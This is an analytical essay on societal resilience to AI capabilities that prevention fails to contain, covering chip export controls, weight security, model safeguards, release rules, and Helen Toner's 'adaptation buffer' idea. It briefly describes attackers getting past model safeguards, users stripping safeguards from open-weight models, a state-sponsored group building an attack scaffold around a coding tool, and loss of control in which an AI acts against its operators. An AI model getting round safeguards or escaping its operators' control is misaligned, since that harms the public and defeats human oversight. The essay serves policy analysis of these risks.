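# Societal resilience to dangerous AI that prevention fails to stop

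## Prevention, defence and recovery on the path from an AI capability to harm

Societal resilience to AI is a society's capacity to keep existing AI capabilities from causing harm, and to limit and repair any harm they still cause. Prevention means measures that stop anyone from developing, releasing or obtaining a dangerous AI capability. Policy on the most advanced systems has relied heavily on prevention, and resilience has only recently become a subject of its own. In July 2026, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) made resilience a fourth pillar of safety research in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control. They cited the growing number of incidents, which they judged to show that efforts to prevent harm are not enough on their own.

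A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it on company servers and lets customers send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A safeguard is a measure that blocks harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it declines certain requests, while others are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Misuse means using a model to cause harm on purpose. Harm can also happen by accident or through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

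### The planning assumption

Planning for resilience assumes that at least one dangerous deployment will occur within the planning period. In such a deployment, somebody releases, steals, copies or misuses an AI system with a dangerous capability, and the system operates without effective controls. This assumption can hold even if prevention succeeds ninety-nine times in a hundred, and it leaves open how bad the one failure will be.

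Some arithmetic with invented numbers may help. Suppose that fifty occasions arise in a decade on which a dangerous capability could escape, and that prevention fails on each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Better prevention that halves the failure rate to 1% brings the chance down to just under 40%, and halves the expected number of escapes from one to one half. A planner facing these odds has good reason to prepare for an escape and also good reason to pay for the better prevention. (Real failures are not independent, since one trick for getting round safeguards may work on many models, so the figures show only the logic.)

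*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, draws on the sociology of accidents to argue that prevention will sometimes fail. Charles Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, however good the safety devices. Companies are now putting AI agents, which act with little supervision, into such systems, and Jackson concludes that planners should expect "normal AI accidents" even where people try to prevent them. This seems right for the accidents Jackson has in mind, a run of incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, each well short of a national catastrophe. Extending the conclusion to a large-scale deliberate attack requires a further premise about who will get hold of the capability.

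Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company predicted that the capabilities needed for such cyberattacks would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound formidable, but Anthropic acted on its prediction by keeping the model off general sale. Few people in the field dispute that such capabilities will spread, because the routes are familiar: theft, leaks, the removal of safeguards, and rivals who never add any.

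### Five steps and where to interrupt them

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents the framework that most later work cites, and describes a causal chain with five steps. In development, someone builds an AI capability. In diffusion, the capability becomes available to various users. In use, someone employs it in a way that could do harm, whether or not they mean to. The initial harm is the first damaging event, which in a case of misuse is the first success in the attacker's plan. Impact is everything bad that follows, such as deaths, lost income and damage to national security.

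Each measure against harm acts just before one of these steps. Measures before development and diffusion, which Bernardi and colleagues call capability-modifying, change which AI systems exist and who can use them. The other three kinds change the world around the AI rather than the AI itself, and they are avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance hinders or deters harmful use by denying the user something the plan requires or by credibly threatening punishment. Defence reduces the initial harm when a harmful use occurs, and remedy reduces the impact that follows from that harm.

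Simpler terms are enough for most purposes. Prevention covers development and diffusion. Defence covers any measure outside the AI model that stops an available capability from causing a first harm, which includes both what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance and what they call defence. Combining them loses little. For attacks on infrastructure, they list better intrusion detection under avoidance and AI tools that find and patch flaws under defence, but in practice the same security team would run both. Recovery, which they call remedy, covers measures that limit and repair the damage after a first harm. Resilience is defence and recovery together, with the capacity to keep improving both.

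One can write the chain as a product:

expected harm = P(capability is available) × P(harmful use, if available) × P(first harm, if used) × expected damage, if a first harm occurs

Prevention lowers the first factor, defence the second and third, and recovery the last. Halving any one of them halves the expected harm. The planning assumption in effect sets the first factor to one for a fixed capability, such as building a working software attack, rather than for whatever the best model can do. The factors also influence each other. A prison sentence comes after the harm, but its main value is in deterring the next attempt, which is why Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as avoidance. Similarly, backups make extortion less profitable because victims who can restore their files have less reason to pay a ransom.

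Climate policy has long made the same division, between mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation addresses the source of the problem, as prevention does for AI, by cutting net carbon dioxide emissions. Adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that still happens; the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the examples of flood defences and changes in which crops farmers grow. Building sea walls is not treated as a reason to burn more coal, and adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues. The parallel is weaker in some respects, because AI capabilities change within months and because, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, the paths from an AI system to a harm are far more indirect and unpredictable than those from emissions to warming.

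### One intrusion, step by step

The American Hospital Association (2026) ranks AI-generated and AI-assisted attacks among the top three cyber risks to health care for the year. The table traces a hypothetical attack in which a criminal group uses AI to break into a hospital's network. It starts with the making of the model, ends with the harm to patients, and gives one countermeasure for each step.

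| Step | What happens | One measure | Term in Bernardi and colleagues | Broader term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find software flaws and write attack code | The company trains the model to refuse requests for attack tools | Development intervention | Prevention |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to the group | The company releases it only to vetted organisations | Diffusion intervention | Prevention |
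| Use | The group has the model write tailored emails to hospital staff | The hospital takes staff names and contact details off its public pages | Avoidance | Defence |
| Initial harm | An employee gives away a password and the group enters the network | The hospital requires a second proof of identity at login | Defence | Defence |
| Impact | The group encrypts patient records and the hospital cancels care | The hospital restores its systems from offline backups | Remedy | Recovery |

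The first two measures depend on the company, and both fail if the group runs an open-weight model of similar ability. They also have a drawback that the other three mostly avoid. Attackers and the hospital's own security staff both look for flaws in software, so a safeguard that blocks this work blocks it for both. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release of models with this ability would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. In the meantime, it gave access to selected companies and to maintainers of critical software. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals three tiers of access, with looser blocking than ordinary customers get.

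The hospital's own measures work whichever model the group used, and even if it used none. Requiring a second proof of identity protects against a stolen password equally well whether a person or an AI model wrote the email used to steal it. The weakness of these measures is that thousands of hospitals each have to take them, whereas a handful of companies control the release of frontier models.

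Recent intrusions show how much can depend on the last row. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals, told people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). A month later doctors at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postponed operations, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper after a suspected ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that investigators were looking at whether the attackers had come in through an IT supplier that was compromised months before. These cases are evidence of the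 impact of hospital intrusions in general, but not of what AI adds at the earlier steps.

The impact of an attack can also spread beyond its targets. The American Hospital Association describes a study of a month-long ransomware attack on four hospitals in 2021. During the attack, two neighbouring emergency departments that were not hit saw more patients, longer waits and more strokes. A hospital's capacity to recover therefore depends partly on spare beds at nearby hospitals.

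The boundary between defence and recovery depends on which harm is treated as the first. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they advise fixing one harm of interest and working out the other steps from there. For example, a hospital might use network segmentation, which divides a network into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. Segmentation counts as recovery if the first harm is the break-in, because it limits the damage afterwards, but as defence if the first harm is the loss of patient records, because it comes before that loss. The hospital should buy it either way, but anyone comparing two resilience plans needs to know which harm each planner started from.

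### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts measures by when they act in relation to a shock. Resistance reduces the likelihood or severity of the shock before it happens. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock. Recovery restores normal operation, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. In the report's cyberattack examples, a second login factor provides resistance, while network segmentation and backup infrastructure provide absorption. Restoring systems from offline copies is recovery, and reporting incidents so that others can learn from the attack is adaptation.

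This scheme separates tasks that the causal chain groups under "remedy". Keeping an emergency department open on paper records requires different staff, equipment and drills from rebuilding its servers. However, the four functions do not clearly separate measures taken before the AI capability becomes available from those taken after. Bengio and colleagues include third-party audits that flag risks before deployment among their general resistance measures, but these audits count as prevention on the causal chain.

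The two schemes also use "adaptation" and "resilience" in nearly opposite ways. For Bernardi and colleagues, adaptation is the whole set of measures downstream of diffusion, and resilience is the capacity to keep producing those measures by identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, measuring the results and starting again. For Bengio and colleagues, adaptation is one of the four parts of resilience. Their glossary, however, defines resilience as absorbing, adapting to and recovering from shocks, which leaves out resistance. The hospital's second login factor therefore counts as a resilience measure in one chapter but falls outside the glossary's definition.

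Other writers use "resilience" in different senses. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, note that scholars have used the word for an attribute, a process and an outcome. They measure a country's coping capacity (absorbing a shock and recovering from it soon after) separately from its adaptive capacity (longer-term policy, including policy that makes harm less likely). They point out that the two can conflict, because coping preserves a system and adaptation may replace it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the word to a society's ability to endure the emergency measures themselves, such as a shutdown of critical infrastructure to contain a runaway AI system. Two governments that both report spending on resilience could therefore be funding different things.

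These definitions differ most sharply on the screening of DNA orders. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Screening means checking the sequence for signs of a dangerous organism, and often checking the customer too, before anything ships. To a biosecurity official this looks like prevention, since it stops an attacker from getting the material for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues classify it as resistance, which they treat as a form of resilience, and Gandhi and colleagues classify it as adaptive capacity. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also treats it as societal resilience, but defines the term as helping communities cope with and recover from disturbances, which hardly fits a check made before any disturbance.

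Specifying what screening is meant to prevent resolves most of the disagreement. Screening can prevent an attack, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or obtaining an AI model that can help design a pathogen. It acts just before use, by withholding a resource that the plan requires, so it counts as avoidance in the terms used by Bernardi and colleagues and as defence in the wider sense. This classification is useful in practice because screening still works after the model has escaped. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a frontier model, an open-weight copy or a textbook. This protection requires that the attacker has to buy the DNA and that the supplier screens orders.

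## How prevention works and where it fails

Governments and AI companies have five main ways to stop a dangerous AI capability from being built and spreading. They can control the chips used to train and run models, guard trained weights against theft, add safeguards, restrict what developers release, and reach agreements with other states. How much effort these methods deserve depends first on how bad a single failure could be.

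### The case for stopping a capability at its source

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far mainly by luck, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

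His best-known example is an imagined world where physics lets anyone build a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make without the resources of a state. In the imagined world, a few people among billions would build a bomb, and ordinary policing could not stop them all.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every small group, no global authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as roughly the death of 15% of the world's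 population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true. His drastic remedies include surveillance close enough to stop an individual in the act.

The possibility of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is the best argument for prevention because it applies where defence and recovery are weakest. A society can learn from a bad cyberattack and rebuild, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic that kills a large share of its people. It is not known whether any AI capability is a black ball, but a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen would come much closer than one that finds software flaws.

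*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats of retaliation can restrain rival states, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so states must limit what terrorists can do. It proposes a nonproliferation plan modelled on the controls on weapons of mass destruction, with AI chips in place of enriched uranium. The plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from diverting them. Information security protects model weights and research ideas. AI security consists of safeguards against misuse of the models that companies offer to the public.

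### Chips

Chip controls block the training of rival frontier models and limit how many copies anyone can run. They work only if computing power largely determines capability and a few firms make the chips. Both conditions hold fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark performance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains that TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

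Hendrycks and colleagues would have the government license each chip sale and have sellers report every resale. Inspectors would compare declared stocks with what is on site. Chips could also check their own location by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. This method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

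Export controls on advanced chips have several gaps, of which smuggling is the most obvious. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance responded to doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had been acquiring high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. The US has also loosened its controls. From January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, according to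 Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Renting chips is harder to control than buying them, because no chip crosses a border. A Chinese lab can train a model on Nvidia hardware in someone else's data centre abroad. The January 2026 rule partly addresses remote use by requiring customer checks and remote-access safeguards for an export to qualify for case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie notes.

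Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given result requires. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within a day overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). One leaderboard does not establish general parity, but it does show that chip controls are more reliable at keeping labs behind the overall frontier than at keeping them from reaching any fixed level of capability. The controls also do very little to stop a criminal who downloads a finished model, because running a model takes far less hardware than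 training one.

### Model weights

Whoever steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights requires the usual layers of computer security and close attention to staff. An employee may copy the weights for money, under pressure from a foreign government, or because they believe everyone should have them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and ideological insiders, but they call security against a superpower "implausible". It could take years of extreme effort and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies rely. At most of these companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Their plan therefore tolerates some risk of theft by a rival state. They argue that public release would be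 worse because it would give terrorists access to the model, and terrorists are far more likely than states to use a bioweapon. This is reasonable as long as the state that steals the weights keeps them secret. If it lets its own companies publish comparable models, the difference between theft and public release matters less.

Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. US officials have considered restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Outsiders know little about how well companies protect their weights, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose a theft.

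### Safeguards

Safeguards block misuse by people who reach a model through its developer. They work only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Companies combine refusal training and filters with identity checks for customers who want fewer restrictions. Some also build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone bypassed the safeguards.

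Prevention has made real progress, but attackers can automate their attempts to get around it and share whatever works. Layering filters also helps less than it appears to. Three filters that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely, because a request disguised well enough to get past one filter has a good chance of getting past the next.

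Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the servers it runs on, and that users can often remove its safeguards easily. A safeguard on the best closed model therefore protects against a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. For cyberattacks, that now takes months rather than years.

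Developers also have to decide which safeguards a model needs before they know everything it will be able to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe several ways in which users add ability after release:

- They can spend more computing power on each answer. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family performed on a par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.
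- They can build a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work over many steps. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- They can add restricted data. Some specialised data sets have improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

A pre-release test can miss all of this. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what an attacker with given resources could get from the model in a given time, and that developers keep monitoring the model after release. Such monitoring also depends on the developer still hosting the model.

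### Release rules and licensing

Release rules apply to a developer's own decision to sell or publish a model. They need legal authority, a reliable way to measure danger, and a government willing to forgo some of the benefits of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For models that stay on company servers, they prefer liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

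American law has mostly not regulated published model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones because officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time. The government later rolled that rule back. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are public.

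The US government has tried to license access to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government was concerned about the models' hacking ability, and it had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. An article in Lawfare treats the release as a market response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before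 then, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the supply. Still, for those weeks every law-abiding customer, including those defending networks, lost access to Anthropic's two models, while anyone could download a rival's.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* examines whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. That depends on whether a good substitute exists. When nobody else has a comparable model, the restriction works for a while.

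A general ban on open weights has less support than the public argument suggests. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, writes that Anthropic has never advocated one and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The harder question is which models are too dangerous to release openly. As CNAS observes, officials without reliable measures of danger will sometimes misjudge, and an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads widely.

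Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's rules matter most. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* argues that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and must therefore have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That judgement may be changing. Cheung and Wang see officials converging on a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access over the internet. The draft also exempts anything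 already public and promises simplified licences for open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats it as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The effect of the controls depends heavily on how freely the ministry grants the simplified licences, and even a strict version would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

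### Agreement between states

A rule in one country can lead people to misuse models from another instead. International agreement is meant to prevent this. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common guidelines on what deployed models must refuse, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency channels. Common guidelines would stop attackers from choosing whichever system is least restrictive.

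The two governments have a shared interest in an agreement, since neither gains from terrorists with better weapons, but an agreement would also require a way to check compliance. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in the same collection, notes that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprints that make arms control easier, and that states have never agreed on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. The channel could help contain a crisis, but it does not restrict what anyone builds or publishes.

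### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than could have built them, and advocates of prevention often cite this as a precedent. AI Frontiers gives three reasons to doubt that the spread of AI will be as limited. AI has many more civilian uses. It has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. And the value of an AI model depends on how good it is, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position.

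The second difference weakens the comparison most. Chips are the closest match to uranium because they are physical objects that officials can count and track. But each bomb uses up its own fissile material, whereas people can copy an AI model without limit after a single training run. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant.

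The third difference supports the critics' case less than they think. It holds for competition between states, where last year's model may be worth little. But an attacker who wants to break into a poorly protected hospital needs only a model good enough for that job. For such attacks, AI capability does have a threshold, and an old model that has crossed it stays dangerous until the target improves its defenses.

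The comparison holds up only in its claim that restrictions provide time. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the controlling country a window before competitors catch up. On the other side, Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse but gives policymakers time to build resilience.

### What enforcement costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against relying on prevention in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger the justification it needs. They regard chip controls as modest and voluntary testing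 before release as milder still. The June order on Anthropic's models looks extraordinary by all three of their criteria.

Their main argument is that controls on AI would keep expanding. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable because it is hard to build a bomb without uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so a government determined to prevent its spread would have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight models, then on online access, and perhaps on where researchers may travel. Governments would face the same demands with the next powerful technology. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

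Kapoor and Narayanan also consider prevention brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. If that happened, a society that had relied on prevention alone would suffer more damage. They prefer to spread defences across society, and point to automated tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any human. These tools were freely available to attackers, but defenders gained more from them.

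That record is good evidence about software, where defenders can patch and try again, though Kapoor and Narayanan concede that even there the early years of internet worms were painful. It is much weaker evidence about pandemics. Bostrom would reply that with a black ball, waiting for demonstrated harm means waiting too long. Kapoor and Narayanan do allow for precaution when the justification is strong enough, and they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders in any case, so the remaining disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The case for restrictive measures is strongest for a few biological capabilities. It is weak for general hacking skill, which many developers will soon have and which defenders also need.

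### Many developers

Prevention has to work for every developer that can build the capability. Suppose that there are 30 of them, and that each has a 5% chance per year of publishing a dangerous model or losing control of its weights. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one release is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³⁰ ≈ 79%

Halving each developer's chance from 5% to 2.5% still leaves a total chance of 53%. To bring the total down to 10%, each developer would have to reach about 0.35%, roughly a fourteenth of the original 5%. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the true chances.

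If thirty developers each have a 5% chance of a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release is 79%. Halving the number of developers lowers that to 54%, and halving each developer's chance lowers it to 53%. Chip controls work mainly by keeping the number of developers small, whereas security and release rules lower each developer's chance. Halving either one helps more than the drop in the yearly figure suggests. If a release is equally likely at any time of year, the average wait for the first one doubles, from about eight months to about sixteen.

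In practice, developers' chances of a release are correlated, because their safeguards share weaknesses and because commercial pressure may push several of them to publish in the same season. In the extreme case, where all 30 release together or none does, the probability of any release in a given year is 5%. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose each developer's chance is 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in the tenth. The average chance is still 5%, and the expected number of releases is still 1.5 a year. But the probability of at least one release in a given year is about 51%, lower than if the chances were independent, and the tenth year brings nearly ten releases on average.

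Correlation thus makes quiet years more common and bad years much worse. It also makes prevention aimed at shared causes more valuable. A single decision by the Chinese government could change the odds for every Chinese developer at once, while better security at one company cannot.

### Whether assuming failure brings it about

Some object that planning for a release makes one more likely. A developer that wants to publish can say that somebody else will do it anyway, and that holding back alone would change little. If one of the 30 developers reduces its chance of a release from 5% to zero, the yearly chance of at least one release falls only from 78.5% to 77.4%. But if all 30 reason this way, they give up the whole improvement from 79% to 53%. The small effect of acting alone is a good reason to adopt a rule that binds all the developers, but a poor reason for any one of them to publish.

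A government can expect some dangerous release within ten years and still refuse to permit one today, because the planning assumption does not imply that any particular model will escape, or that it will escape soon. Delay is useful even if a model is eventually released, because defenders can use an extra two years to patch software and stockpile protective equipment.

Preparing for a release that never comes also does much less harm than failing to prepare for one that does. Backups, patches and disease detection cost money, but a country could use most of them against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks even if no release occurred. If it wrongly counted on prevention, it would face the attack with none of them in place. The objection does have some force in politics, because officials may misread the assumption as a claim that a release is inevitable and stop trying to prevent it,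 especially if they find prevention expensive.

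## The delay before a dangerous capability spreads

The time that prevention gives defenders runs out because reproducing an existing capability gets cheaper every year, even as building the best model gets more expensive.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how AI capabilities spread. Chips and training methods improve, so the same money buys a more capable model each year. More developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The developers who already spend the most also get better models for their money, which they call the performance effect. So the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, and others follow.

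Suppose a capability costs $300 million to train when it first appears, and efficiency triples every year (both numbers are invented). Reproducing it would then cost $100 million after one year, about $11 million after three and about $1.2 million after five. Meanwhile, the leading companies raise their budgets to stay ahead of one another, so the best model gets more expensive to train.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls on chips can limit how many companies can build the huge clusters that frontier models require, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Eight chips may eventually be enough to run a model that helps a novice attack the power grid.

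Toner wrote that a task often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming chip in only a couple of years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a shorter delay in *Open-weight models*, finding that models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

Running costs can fall quickly too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared pairs of models by price on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect what each company chooses to charge.

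### Toner's argument for adaptation buffers

Toner accepts most of the case for strict nonproliferation. She agrees that AI is improving at coding and scientific research, and that good enough AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. She also agrees that some people will attempt such attacks, that society cannot now reliably stop them, and that a single successful one could kill thousands or even millions. She rejects only the conclusion that the sole way to manage this risk is to keep such models from spreading at all.

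Toner objects that the level of skill that makes a model dangerous stays the same as the frontier moves. A model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid will still be good enough when other models have far surpassed it. The number of people who can afford such a model keeps growing, so a government trying to stop all of them would have to watch more and more people and equipment, with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

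Many supporters of open models show that restrictions will not work and stop there. Toner points out that this leaves the danger in place. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to scale up vaccine production quickly. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

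She also acknowledges that the strategy could fail, because the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. New techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She does not extend the argument to loss of control over AI, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

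The argument is convincing against a permanent ban, but fewer people may want one than Toner's essay implies. She attributes that position to Hendrycks and colleagues, but their paper also describes nonproliferation as a way to give policymakers time. She reports that other advocates, when pressed, often want a delay of a year or two, which she supports. Whether defenders can finish their work during a delay is a harder question, and the eventual failure of a restriction is no evidence that they will be ready by then.

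### Comparing the buffer with the time a defence needs

The buffer is the difference between two dates:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders know the capability is coming

If a defence takes longer than that to put in place, attackers have the capability for a while before the defence is ready:

exposure = time the defence needs − buffer

Suppose a company demonstrates a new attack skill in a closed model on 1 March, and an open-weight model with the same skill appears on 1 September. Defenders have a buffer of six months. A defence that takes four weeks to put in place will be ready in time, but one that takes eighteen months will leave a year of exposure.

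The buffer grows to eight months if the second developer holds its model back until 1 November. It would grow by another four months if defenders had learned from tests the previous November that the skill was coming. With both changes, the buffer is a year, and the slow defence leaves six months of exposure instead of twelve.

Delaying release requires every developer close to the capability to cooperate, and a single holdout can cancel the gain, whereas forecasting doesn't require such agreement. Toner favours more of the trials in which companies compare how well people do dangerous tasks with and without a model's help. But defenders have to believe a forecast enough to spend money on it, and some work, such as using the model to search software for flaws, can't start until the model exists.

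Both dates vary from group to group. An AI company's staff know about a new capability before a hospital does. Criminals may need weeks to learn how to use a newly published model, or they may get a similar service earlier by getting around a closed model's safeguards.

### How long the lag has been

Researchers have mostly measured something simpler than the buffer: the lag between a closed model and an open-weight model that performs equally well.

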